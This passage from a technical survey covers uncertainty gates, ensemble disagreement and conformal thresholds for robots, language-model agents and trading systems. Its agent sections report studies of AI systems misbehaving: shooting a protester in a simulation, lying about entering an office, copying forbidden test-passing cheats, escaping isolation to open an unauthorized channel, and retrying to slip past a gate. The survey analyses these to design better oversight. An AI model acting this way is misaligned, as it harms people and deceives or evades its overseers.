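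In simulations by Singh and colleagues, a robot policy proposes an action sequence, the computer adds random noise to make several candidates, and a scorer picks one. An action counts as unsafe mainly if it presses on an object harder than experts normally do. Without a gate, 8.6% of executed actions were unsafe. They trained a small network to predict whether an action would be unsafe from the camera images, the candidate action and the task. The gate lets an action through if its predicted risk is below a threshold.

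They chose the threshold so that unsafe executions made up at most ε − 1/(n + 1) of the n calibration decisions. With a limit ε of 5% and 375 decisions, that allows at most 17 unsafe executions.

This formula limits unsafe executions as a share of all decisions, although the paper states the bound as a share of executed actions. If the gate opened for 300 of 375 decisions and 17 of those executions were unsafe, the unsafe share would be 4.5% of all decisions but 5.7% of executed actions. With a useless score, the gate could open at random on about 55% of decisions and satisfy the formula, yet 8.6% of executed actions would be unsafe.

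Singh and colleagues tested the stricter version by repeatedly splitting their data at random into training, calibration and test sets:

| Test conditions | Unsafe share of executed actions (median) | Splits within the 5% limit | Decisions executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as calibration | 2.7% | 86% | 78% |
| A setting that made the tasks harder | 4.1% | 81% | 71% |
| Objects not in the calibration set | 3.8% | 78% | 69% |
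| A different set of tasks | 4.4% | 79% | 72% |
| More noise than in calibration | 8.7% | 34% | 84% |

The four mild shifts that the bound is said to survive include the unshifted case. The bound was counted as surviving a shift if the median stayed below 5%, even though roughly one split in five exceeded that level.

The bound failed when the level of noise added to the actions exceeded 0.20, the top of the calibrated range. At 0.21 the median unsafe share was already 5.4%, and at 0.30 it was 11.2%. In the test at 0.25, the gate opened more often than before, although the unsafe share had tripled. Singh and colleagues recommend calibrating over a wider range than the one expected in use, but this helps only if someone knows which conditions might vary.

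The learned score did not transfer to another policy either. Applied unchanged to π0-FAST, it met the limit on 42% of splits, compared with 84% in a separate experiment calibrated for that policy. Results also varied across new tasks. When three objects were left out of training, the median unsafe share was 9.4% for a ketchup bottle, 5.7% for milk and 5.2% for tomato sauce. The paper reports the last two as successes, though both are slightly over the limit.

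When all the tasks were in the training data, the worst task met the limit on 93% of splits with a separate threshold for each task, up from 71% without one. Separate thresholds need at least 19 calibration decisions per task, the same minimum as for a 5% false-alarm rate.

Disagreement among the candidates could not replace the learned score, and it met the limit on only 12% of splits. It correlated at 0.98 with the amount of added noise and hardly at all with safety. The candidates were noisy copies of one action, so the result does not apply to separately trained members. All of these tests took place in simulation.

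### Adjusting the threshold from feedback

If conditions keep changing, any fixed threshold will eventually be out of date. In 2021 Gibbs and Candès proposed adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the target error level after each outcome, making the next prediction more cautious after a miss and slightly less cautious after a correct prediction. Yang, Kim and Park (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization*, credit it as the first such method for arbitrary data streams.

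A related method, quantile tracking, is easier to follow because it adjusts the threshold directly. Suppose the system draws an interval of width q on each side of a predicted steering angle, and an error means that the right angle was outside. After each step,

qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + γ(errₜ − α)

where errₜ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, α is the target error rate and γ is the step size. With α = 10% and γ = 0.5 degrees, an error widens the interval by 0.45 degrees and a correct prediction narrows it by 0.05. These changes balance if there are nine correct predictions for every error.

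The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the changes over T steps:

average error − α = (q_{T+1} − q₁) / (γT)

The width cannot grow without limit, because errors stop once the interval covers every possible answer. The right-hand side therefore shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer, for any data. If a prediction can be off by at most 10 degrees, the gap is at most 21/T, which is 2.1 percentage points after 1,000 steps but 21 points after 100. A short run could therefore have an error rate of 31% without violating the guarantee. The guarantee also covers only the average error rate, so a robot could make all its errors in one minute and be over-cautious for the next hour.

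The step size is hard to choose. A large one makes the interval adapt quickly but also fluctuate, and Yang and colleagues point out that the best value depends on how much conditions will shift, which nobody knows in advance. Gibbs and Candès later ran several step sizes in parallel to get around this.

*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2025) used quantile tracking to decide when a robot should ask for help. A robot arm learned to wipe away a drawn line by following a straight path. During deployment, the human expert switched to a zigzag, a concept shift after which policies trained on the old demonstrations could still agree on the straight path. Each expert correction that fell outside the interval widened it, and the robot asked for help when the interval was wide. After the switch, the robot asked more often and learned the new movement faster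 than with EnsembleDAgger, the earlier method based on ensemble variance.

### When feedback is rare or one-sided

A robot learns the right action only when a person supplies it, whereas a trading system sees a gain or loss after most trades. Zhao and colleagues compensate for sparse feedback by dividing the step size by the probability of receiving it. If an expert responds to one step in ten, each response counts ten times as much, and an error widens the steering interval by 4.5 degrees instead of 0.45. This preserves the long-run average but can make the interval erratic. In a test on share prices, with the true price revealed 10% of the time, the correction produced much wider intervals when the step size was large. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that their guarantee is asymptotic, whereas robot runs are finite.

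The correction fails entirely if some situations never produce feedback, because the probability is then zero. A gate can easily create such situations, since it determines which actions can be checked.

Some systems get feedback only on the actions the gate allows. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) studies a language model that receives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on its answers and no feedback when it declines a question. Lee, Jung and Park use each decision to infer what other thresholds would have done. If an action with an uncertainty score of 3 goes ahead and fails, every threshold above 3 would also have allowed that failure, so it counts against all of them. If a threshold of 2 blocks an action, every lower threshold would have blocked it too, but nobody learns what would have happened under a higher one.

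Their method picks thresholds at random, favouring those with good records, and keeps the error rate among answered questions close to a chosen limit in the long run. Because the choice is random, the method sometimes tries a looser threshold. This is tolerable when an error leads only to a thumbs-down, but with a robot, a threshold might be found too loose only after the robot has broken something.

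In the reverse case, an expert gives the right answer only after the gate has closed. Nobody checks the actions that went ahead, so the labelled cases are all ones that already looked uncertain. They include no confident mistakes, not even those that every ensemble member makes. Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, solve this by also sending random cases to the expert, whatever their score. Each answer shows how every possible threshold would have done on that case.

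For T cases, the share sent to the expert is T^(−1/3), which is 10% of 1,000 cases or 1% of a million. The expected share of cases that receive a correct prediction set falls short of the chosen level by an amount that shrinks at the same rate. Skalse and colleagues prove that choosing which cases to send more cleverly cannot improve on random selection in the worst case. However, their proof assumes that the system's actions do not influence which cases come next, which is false for a controller. Yang and colleagues allow for such influence, but their method requires feedback after every prediction on whether it was right.

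### Separate thresholds for closing and reopening

A score that hovers around its threshold makes the gate open and close repeatedly. If the threshold is 2 and the scores are 1.8, 2.1, 1.9, 2.2, 1.7 and 1.4, control switches four times. Hysteresis reduces this switching by using a lower threshold for reopening than for closing. If the gate closes at 2 but reopens only below 1.5, the same scores switch control twice.

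Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, a forerunner of ThriftyDAgger, measured the burden on a human supervisor as

burden = L × (number of switches) + (number of human actions)

where L is the time one switch takes, counted in actions. Taking over ten times for two actions each requires 20 switches and costs 20L + 20. Taking over twice for ten actions each costs 4L + 20. If a switch takes as long as ten actions, the burdens are 220 and 60.

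In simulation, LazyDAgger reduced switches by an average of 60% compared with SafeDAgger, which uses one threshold, and the policies performed about as well. On a real robot that handled fabric, it also made 60% fewer switches and had a 60% higher success rate. Unlike most gates, its reopening rule can compare the person's actual action with the policy's while the person is in control, so it does not need to estimate whether they would agree. A robot whose fallback is to stop has no human action to compare with and must wait for the score to fall.

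Smoothing the score over time also reduces switching, but it delays both closing and reopening the gate. Li tested this in *RSCA* with ensemble variance on small simulated control tasks. The smoothed signal kept 90% of its previous value at every step, so a signal that starts at zero takes seven steps to pass the halfway mark even if the new evidence is unambiguous. With noisy observations, smoothing cut the number of switches from 25.1 to 1.0 per run. But when gravity rose to its highest setting, the smoothed gate failed in 20% of runs and the unsmoothed one in none. A lower threshold for reopening avoids the delay in closing, because the gate still closes at the first high score.

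A conformal bound on false alarms covers only the first time the gate closes. The fallback then changes the course of the run, so the run no longer resembles the calibration runs and the reopening threshold needs its own test.

### Learned rules for rejection

Sawarni and colleagues use data on outcomes, rather than a single score and threshold, to determine which disagreements should close the gate. They study choices between two options, such as whether to give a patient a treatment. Their method uses half of the data to find the best policy and all others that perform almost as well. Each of these others defines a possible gate, which closes wherever that policy and the best one disagree. The method then uses the other half of the data to choose among the gates, valuing a closed gate slightly more than a random choice between the two options.

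These policies differ because there is not enough data to determine which is better, whereas the members of a deep ensemble differ because of their random seeds. The shortfall relative to the best policy that always decides shrinks roughly as 1/n with n cases, instead of the usual 1/√n. The proof requires a limited class of simple policies, so it does not extend directly to large neural networks.

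*DEGRE* trained a small network to predict when an ensemble would misread a medical image. The network receives the ensemble's confidence and the entropy of its averaged prediction. The paper calls this entropy "disagreement", but it measures total uncertainty. For a task with two classes, it can be calculated from the confidence, so it adds no information.

The threshold was set from two stated goals, 99% accuracy on accepted images and a 5% rejection rate, with a penalty for missing each. Across twelve datasets, the learned rule scored 68% lower than a standard ensemble on a measure of the error rate averaged over all possible rejection rates.

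The improvement at the chosen threshold could be much smaller. On brain scans with possible bleeding, that measure fell from 0.033 to 0.009 for a five-member ensemble. The published percentages fit a test set of 30 images, of which the standard gate rejected five and the learned gate two. Each gate let through two wrong diagnoses, so the learned gate saved a doctor three checks but prevented no additional errors. Its accuracy of 93% on accepted images was well short of the goal. It also learned from the ensemble's mistakes on held-out images from the same datasets, so the combinations of confidence and entropy that indicate an error could differ on images from another scanner.

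## Does the method carry over to language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a policy whose actions are text. It reads a task and the results of its earlier steps, then writes a message or a tool call, which is a structured command such as "issue a refund" with an order number and an amount. Engineers can gate such an agent just as they gate a robot arm, but they can't build a deep ensemble in the usual way, by training the same model several times. Training a frontier model is so expensive that nobody repeats it five times to measure how much the resulting models disagree. Engineers have to build the ensemble from something cheaper, and what they choose determines what they can learn from its disagreement.

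### Four substitutes for retraining

| Members of the ensemble | What differs between them | What disagreement mostly reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated samples from one model | Random choices of words | How undecided that model is, for whatever reason |
| One model with rephrased prompts | The wording of the task | Sensitivity to wording, and ambiguity in the task |
| Several fine-tunings of one base model | The last stage of training | Gaps in the fine-tuning data |
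| Models from different developers | Data, design and training | Differences in knowledge, ability and trained behaviour |

The easiest way to approximate an ensemble is to sample the same language model repeatedly. The model usually picks each word at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The spread of those answers reflects the model's uncertainty but not the reason for it, which was also the problem with the hedging network in the first section. The samples can also agree on a wrong answer. If a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, five samples will all contain it in 77% of cases.

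*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) tests whether samples from one model behave like ensemble members. A member that lacks a piece of knowledge should go wrong on every question that depends on it, so its errors should occur together. Independent samples showed no detectable pattern of this kind, as expected, since they all come from the same weights. The pattern did appear when all the questions in a pass shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. A team that reuses seeds could therefore mistake an artefact of the seed for a difference in knowledge.

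Rephrasing the prompt changes the input but not the model. In the robot tests, each new wording produced its own consistent error. Princeton University's *Key Findings*, which summarize tests of agents on general assistant tasks and airline customer service, report that sensitivity to superficial rewording varies a lot between models. The same amount of disagreement between wordings can therefore mean different things for different agents.

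The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes two refinements meant to improve uncertainty estimates from a single model. The first asks the model for clarifications of the task to remove ambiguity, then attributes the remaining uncertainty to a lack of knowledge. The second repeats the question with the model's earlier answers added to the prompt and measures how much the probabilities change. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) reports that the second method helps mainly on questions with several right answers.

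#### Fine-tuned copies

Fine-tuning several copies of one base model comes closer to a real ensemble. The usual way to do this with limited compute is LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. But LoRA copies branch off at the very end of their common training run, and Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) found in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* that ensemble members differ less the later they branch off, with the loss of diversity following a simple power law.

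The same study measures how much of a language model's error an ensemble can reveal. The loss here is the penalty for predicting the next word badly, and part of it is unavoidable, because text is partly unpredictable. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues split the rest in two:

average loss of the members − unavoidable loss = (average loss of the members − loss of the ensemble) + (loss of the ensemble − unavoidable loss)

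The first bracket is the improvement from pooling the members' predictions. It is zero when they all agree, so it measures disagreement. The second bracket is the error that remains after pooling, including the errors the members share.

Both parts of the avoidable loss shrink as models grow, but at different rates. In one family of models trained on web text, disagreement falls in proportion to N^(−0.162) and the remaining error in proportion to N^(−0.240), where N is the number of parameters. Making the models ten times larger therefore cuts disagreement by 31% and the remaining error by 42%. If disagreement made up 10% of the avoidable loss before, it would make up about 12% afterwards. This is mildly encouraging for ensembles of large models, though the shares depend on an estimate of the unavoidable loss, which nobody can measure directly. Because disagreement falls as models grow, a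 threshold set on small models would be too high for large ones, as with Kirsch's image classifiers.

#### Models from different developers

Models from different developers differ in their data, design and training. Hamidieh and colleagues set three conditions for a useful group of models. The models should cover a range of plausible answers, not be near-copies of one another, and be about equally good if their answers are weighted equally. The researchers used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different company.

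Zerhoudi's survey simulation allows a direct comparison between model disagreement and repeated sampling. For five of the six models, the spread of a model's own samples predicted its errors in comparisons between countries hardly better than guessing, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.58. Disagreement between the models gave 0.75 to 0.80 on the same estimates. Sampling spread became useful when Zerhoudi pooled it over all six models to predict errors in their average, where it did as well as disagreement (0.88 against 0.87).

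Language models can act differently in the same situation. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) gave language models control of a simulated armed robot and asked them only to deliver a package. When a protester blocked the entrance, GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs. Three other models, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Astra 6.2, never shot anyone.

Suppose a gate reran GPT-5.6 five times in that scene and each run had a 70% chance of ending in a shooting. All five runs would agree on shooting 17% of the time, and a majority would choose it 84% of the time, so a majority vote would lead to a shooting more often than a single run. Adding any one of the three models that never shot would have produced a disagreement whenever any GPT-5.6 run ended in a shooting. That disagreement probably has more to do with how the developers trained their models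 to behave than with any gap in knowledge, but it would still be a good reason to call a person.

### Comparing actions instead of words

Two steering angles are easy to subtract, but two sentences can differ in every word and mean the same thing. Hamidieh and colleagues handle this with a similarity function s, which gives 1 for two responses with the same meaning and less for others. One common choice turns each response into a list of numbers with a language model and measures the angle between the lists. They then compute

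sampling uncertainty = 1 − average s between two responses from the same model

total uncertainty = 1 − average s between a response from that model and one from another

and take the difference as the epistemic part. This is the same correction as subtracting the distance between two actions from one robot policy.

Take an agent that handles complaints, and let s be 1 if two responses lead to the same act and 0 otherwise. If the agent always proposes a refund, its sampling uncertainty is 0. If half of the other models always propose a refund and half always ask for a receipt, the total uncertainty is 0.5, all of it epistemic. If every model chooses between a refund and a voucher with equal probability, the sampling uncertainty and the total uncertainty are both 0.5, so the epistemic part is 0.

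The published formula averages over all pairs of responses, including each response paired with itself. This makes the sampling uncertainty too low by a fraction 1/n, which is 10% with ten samples and 50% with two, and the missing part is counted as epistemic uncertainty. Leaving out the self-pairs fixes this.

In tests on ten kinds of task, including trivia, summaries and mathematics, the epistemic part separated wrong answers from right ones best when a model's own samples agreed, which is where repeated sampling fails. The separation weakened as the samples varied more, and the score was most informative on tasks with one correct answer, such as factual questions and translation. This limits its use for agents, because many tasks allow several reasonable next steps.

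Similarity of meaning is also a poor guide to similarity of action. A general-purpose similarity score may well rate "refund $40" and "refund $400" as nearly identical, while a shell command and a short program can look completely different and delete the same file. For tool calls, it makes more sense to convert the tool and each argument to a standard form before comparing them, with exact matching for account numbers and a stated tolerance for amounts. For code, it is probably best to run both versions in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, and compare what they change.

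Differences in the order of steps can also cause false alarms. Researchers at Princeton University found that agents choose similar types of action from run to run but carry them out in a different order. If one run looks up a booking and then checks the refund policy, and another does the reverse, a step-by-step comparison counts two disagreements even though the difference is harmless. The order does matter if a run issues the refund before checking the policy. A gate could avoid most false alarms by comparing only the actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, and the checks that came before them.

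### Shared errors across developers

Different developers train on much of the same text, so their models can make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. With three wrong options, models that chose at random would agree a third of the time, but real models agreed substantially more often. For one pair of related Meta models, the rate was 97%. Models agreed on errors more often when they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more often, so upgrading every member of an ensemble could make the remaining errors harder to detect.

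Forecasting shows the same problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. The typical range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. For n forecasters of equal quality whose errors have correlation ρ, the average is as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasters, and three people with a correlation of 0.2 to 2.1. Some of the models' correlation may be unavoidable, because an event that nobody could have predicted counts as an error for every forecaster.

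For a gate, the useful quantity is how often two models give the same wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a measure that multiplies the chance that both models are wrong, given that at least one is, by the chance that they then give the same wrong answer. Suppose two models each get 20 of 100 questions wrong. They are both wrong on 12, and on 9 of these they give the same answer. At least one model is wrong on 28 questions, so the measure is 9/28, or about 32%. A gate that opens whenever the two agree would stop the other 19 and let these 9 through. Teams could compute this measure for each pair of candidate models before deciding which to combine.

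#### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the best model scored 90.5% and a vote among all 15 scored 84.3%.

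The 87% may be less extreme than it sounds. If it is the average share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, questions that only a few models missed would raise it. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would average 67%.

Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help because the models fail together, but their figures support a narrower claim. The 15 models averaged 74.6%, and the vote beat that average by almost ten points and outscored 11 of the 15. It lost to the best model partly because the weakest members, which scored below 60%, had an equal vote. Shared errors still mattered a great deal, since a majority of 15 models with that average accuracy would have been right about 98% of the time if they had failed independently.

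Agreement among models can be a good gate even when their vote is a poor way to choose answers. All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on 5. A gate that opened only when they all chose the same option would therefore have let through 95 right answers and at most 5 wrong ones. But it would have sent at least 205 questions to a lawyer, most of which the best model alone had answered correctly.

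Several of the shared failures also had ordinary causes. Some questions referred to a document the models did not receive, and one depended on a court ruling issued after their training. Models also tended to avoid options such as "none of the above". Giving the models the missing documents would address the first two causes better than adding ensemble members.

#### When disagreement predicts errors anyway

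Disagreement predicted errors well in Zerhoudi's country comparisons (AUROC 0.87), perhaps partly because much of the simulators' shared error cancelled. Cancellation reduced the shared part from 58% of the original error variance to 21%. An ensemble with one model per family reached 0.88, so adding variants from the same family made little difference.

Two of Zerhoudi's checks cast doubt on the AUROC of 0.87. The rule for deciding which estimates were wrong allowed for the simulators' sampling noise, which may have favoured scores related to that noise. When the first check removed this allowance, the AUROC fell to 0.78. The second check kept only the simulators' most frequent answer to each question, which is closer to how an agent acts on its preferred option. The AUROC fell to 0.61 for comparisons and to 0.35 for single countries, where it was worse than guessing. Zerhoudi attributes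 the 0.35 partly to shared bias and partly to how the answers were selected. A gate for agents therefore needs its own test on the actions they propose.

### Self-assessment and action

A simpler gate would ask the agent how confident it is, but results from Princeton University give reasons for caution. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. However, a gate most needs the agent to distinguish the tasks it will solve from those it won't, and that ability improved on some benchmarks but got worse on others.

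The Princeton team also found that larger models are often less consistent from run to run than smaller ones, and suggests this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task. Disagreement between an agent's runs may therefore grow with model size even as disagreement between next-word predictions shrinks. Developers who move to a larger model cannot assume they know whether to raise or lower the disagreement threshold.

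A model's account of what it would do is a poor guide to its behavior. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026), an Anthropic study, tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written scenarios and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. The written answers were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless. When controlling the robot, the models often misunderstood their surroundings and behaved much worse. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenes to provoke failures, so these are not real-world rates.

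An ensemble that compared written answers would have found near-perfect agreement in those situations, so a threshold based on those answers would have given far too much reassurance. The study did not measure disagreement between the models' actions. Comparing actions would not help either if several models misread the same camera image in the same way.

When engineers set a threshold, they label runs as successes or failures. An agent's own report is not a safe source for those labels. In 62 of 100 simulations, Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had. A log of what the robot did would be a much better source.

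### When agents see each other's work

Members of a deep ensemble never exchange information, but language-model agents often work in teams with a shared record. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on what happens when such a record contains a cheat. The agents were given programming problems in which correct code failed one faulty test. They could act honestly by submitting the correct code anyway or reporting the test, or they could cheat by writing code to pass it, which the instructions forbade.

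Among the agents working alone, 7% cheated. The share was 94% among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, and 4% among those that had seen only honest work.

A gate could open whenever two agents submit work of the same kind. If the agents worked alone and failed independently, both would cheat in about 0.5% of cases (0.07²). If the second agent could see the first one's accepted cheat, this would rise to about 6.6% (0.07 × 0.94), or 13 times as high. The agents would also disagree less often, so the gate would open more often even though more of the work was bad.

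Checking for copied text would not reveal this, because in one of the experiments every agent that cheated wrote its own code. The method spread, and perhaps the impression that it was allowed spread too.

Rejecting a cheat only partly prevented other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one labelled as rejected. Agents can therefore copy a bad action that a gate has blocked if they can still see it. It seems safer to remove blocked actions from whatever the other agents read.

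In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw unlabelled work from six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, against 2% of the others. When Vaid had honest agents post warnings about the faulty test, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% without the warnings. The cheating did not always persist, as none of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem.

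Results also differed between models. When it could see an accepted cheat, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The experiments covered one kind of task with one kind of flaw, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so the rates may not carry over to other work. But sharing a file is enough for agents to lose their independence.

The obvious precaution is to collect every member's proposed action before any member sees another's, but this works only if the members stay isolated. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents that were supposed to run in isolation reached the internet during an evaluation and set up an unauthorized channel among themselves.

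### Optimizing against the score

Ensemble members can also lose their independence without communicating, because a search for high scores favours actions that all of them overrate. Developers met a similar problem with single reward models, which learn their scores from human preferences. From 2023, researchers tried to prevent it by training several reward models and subtracting a penalty from the score when the models disagreed.

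A small example shows what the penalty can do. Five reward models score three answers, and the penalized score is their average minus their standard deviation:

| Answer | True quality | Scores | Average | Penalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 4, 7, 10, 11, 13 | 9 | 5.8 |
| C | 3 | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 8 |

Without the penalty, training favours B, which some members overrate wildly. If A and B are the only options, the penalty corrects this and A scores higher. But once the search finds C, which all five members overrate equally, C scores higher than both. The penalty removes the errors that disagreement can reveal, so the remaining errors are increasingly those that all members share. A gate that used the same five models would measure no disagreement about C and let it through.

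Newer work searches for the ensemble's mistakes before a policy exploits them. Formenti and colleagues train two language models as opponents. The first writes an answer on which the reward models should agree, and the second sees that answer and writes an alternative on which they should disagree as much as possible. People could then judge these pairs to provide new training data. In small experiments with an artificial judge in place of people, the trained models produced more pairs on which the ensemble disagreed strongly and also preferred the wrong answer.

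This is a sensible use of disagreement, because a false alarm requires only one extra human judgment. But it cannot find cases like C, because the ensemble members agree. The researchers acknowledge that members may agree on an incorrect preference. To find those cases, people need to check some of the answers on which the members agree.

An agent can search against a gate without any training. If it tries again whenever the gate blocks an action, each attempt is another chance for a bad action to pass. If a harmful action gets through 5% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts passes is 64%. Limiting retries helps, and so does counting a blocked action as evidence against the next one. Engineers can also keep the gate's ensemble members out of the agent's training, so that the agent doesn't learn which actions they overrate. But if those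 members learned from the same data as the ones used in the agent's training, they may well overrate the same actions.

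## How do changes of market regime differ from the shifts that AI systems meet?

A trading system is a policy that observes market data and acts by buying and selling. Its developers also worry that conditions will change after training, and *Trading Confidence* (2026) treats a change of market regime as the financial counterpart of distribution shift. The comparison is reasonable, but markets differ from kitchens and roads in ways that matter for a disagreement gate.

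### What a regime is

A regime is a period in which a market's statistical behaviour is roughly stable. Prices may swing widely for a few months and then settle down, or a pattern that predicted returns for years may stop working. Nobody observes the regime directly, so traders have to infer it. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026) lists methods for doing this, including Hamilton's 1989 Markov-switching model. In this model, the market is always in one of a few hidden states and has a fixed probability of moving to another state each day.

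Suppose daily returns have a standard deviation of 0.7% in a calm market and 2% in a turbulent one. A calm market has a 98% chance of staying calm the next day, and a turbulent one has a 95% chance of staying turbulent. If the probability of turbulence was 3% yesterday, then before trading starts today it is 0.97 × 0.02 + 0.03 × 0.95, or about 5%. The market then falls by 3%. A fall of that size is about 1,100 times as likely in a turbulent market, so by Bayes' rule the probability of turbulence rises to 98%.

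Many traders define regimes by volatility alone, without using hidden states. A common measure is the VIX, an index of expected volatility based on option prices.

A change in the market's direction takes much longer to detect. Suppose prices rise by 0.05% a day on average in one regime and fall by 0.05% in the other, with a standard deviation of 1% in both. Starting from even odds, an observer would need about 590 trading days on average, or more than two years, to become 95% sure which regime the market is in. The regime may have ended by then.

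A regime can also change the meaning of a familiar signal. Macrì, Jaimungal and Lillo (2026), in *Deep reinforcement learning for optimal trading with partial information*, study signals that drift back towards a usual level θ, such as the price gap between two related shares. The level depends on a hidden regime. Over a short time Δt, the expected change in the signal S is

κ Δt (E[θ] − S)

where κ is the speed of the drift and E[θ] is the trader's estimate of the level, given the signal's history. If the gap is 10 and the usual level is 12, the gap should widen. If the regime has moved the level to 8, the gap should narrow, although it is 10 in both cases.

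Macrì and colleagues trained trading agents on simulated signals and on real pairs of shares. The agents earned most when a separate network gave them the probability of each regime, while a forecast of the signal's next value helped little. That network used the signal's history, which may reveal a change that the current value alone does not.

### Averaging and switching

The simplest use of an ensemble in trading is to average its members' actions. Yang, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Applicable Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on order execution, the task of buying or selling a set number of shares at a good price. The table gives the price advantage over simply spreading each order evenly over time, averaged over ten training runs:

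| Policy | March to August 2019 | September 2019 to February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Single policy | 7.43 | 5.30 |
| Average of four, trained separately | 7.87 | 5.98 |
| Average of four, trained together | 8.82 | 6.31 |

The team estimates that one point is worth about 0.5% a year to a fund that trades a fifth of its holdings every day. Averaging separately trained policies therefore added only 0.2% to 0.3% a year. Joint training, which rewarded the group's combined performance and penalized members for choosing the same actions, did better. The experiment shows that averaging can improve actions, but it did not test whether disagreement predicts losses.

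Other systems switch between specialized agents. Qin, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *FineFT*, trained agents for different kinds of market, such as a rally or a slump, and separate networks that measure how familiar current conditions are. When conditions look unfamiliar, a fallback takes over that opens no new positions and closes the current one if it has lost more than 5%.

In tests with borrowed money on four cryptocurrencies from July to December 2023, the system returned between 18% and 84%. It had a higher return than every competing system on only one of the four. But its value never fell more than 24% from a peak, while most competing systems lost more than half their value at some point. One competitor had smaller falls on two of the coins, apparently because it hardly traded, and it lost money on both.

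*Regime-Aware Portfolio Management via Retrieval-Augmented LLM-Guided Expert Switching* (Asadi and Safabakhsh, 2026) describes a system that switches among five trading agents. It finds the three past periods most similar to the last 22 trading days, and a language model then picks an agent for the next five days based on how each one did after those periods. On shares in 30 large companies, the system returned 34%, compared with 26% for what the paper calls the best fixed agent. However, each of the five agents returned more than 26% when tested alone, and one returned 38%, so the 26% is a doubtful baseline. Each figure also comes from a single run.

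### Trading less

Gates that reduce trading when forecasts disagree are rare in this research. *Ensemble RL through Classifier Models* (Xiong, 2025) comes closest. Its system compares the portfolios that two trading agents propose, and classifiers rate how typical each portfolio is of the agent that proposed it. If the portfolios differ by less than a threshold, the system adopts the more typical one. Otherwise, it adopts the less typical one. Nothing in the method makes the less typical portfolio smaller or safer, though Xiong calls this choice conservative.

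Xiong tested the system on the shares in the Dow Jones index in 2020. In a rerun with one random seed, the best version returned 23.3%, compared with 12.6% for the best single agent. Of 15 versions, 8 had a better risk-adjusted return than that agent, with each version's best threshold chosen in hindsight. The agents' returns were also unstable. The agent that earned 12.6% in the rerun had earned about 4% in the original experiment, while another fell from 11% to 2%.

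Sanderink's test of when to stop trading is more careful. The system ranks up to 100 AI-exposed US shares by expected return. Sanderink retrained it every month, tested it on later data from 2016 to February 2025, and kept the last 14 months for a final test. The ranking failed in 2021 and 2024, and volatility did not predict either failure.

A second model predicted how wrong each share's rank would be. The average of these predictions across all shares barely distinguished bad days from good ones (AUROC about 0.55), and the VIX did worse than guessing (0.45). A score based mainly on how well recent rankings had matched actual returns reached 0.72, and 0.75 in the final 14 months. According to Sanderink's earlier study, *When Alpha Breaks* (2026), a gate using this kind of score made the right decision in seven of eight crisis and calm periods.

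But the gate kept the fund out of the market 47% of the time, and this cost more than it saved. The Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return above the risk-free rate by its standard deviation, was 2.73 without the gate and 1.88 for the full system with it. In the final test, the ratio was 1.65 without the gate and 0.93 with it. The largest loss in a crisis shrank only from 7.4% to 6.7%.

Reducing each position in proportion to its uncertainty did not work either. A share ranked at the very top can be wrong by up to 100 percentile points, and one in the middle by at most 50. Predicted error therefore tends to be highest for the strongest forecasts, with a typical rank correlation of 0.62 between predicted error and forecast strength. As a result, this method mostly reduces the positions that are expected to earn the most. Sanderink instead reduced only the most uncertain 15% of positions,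 by 30% each.

### How far to trust a backtest

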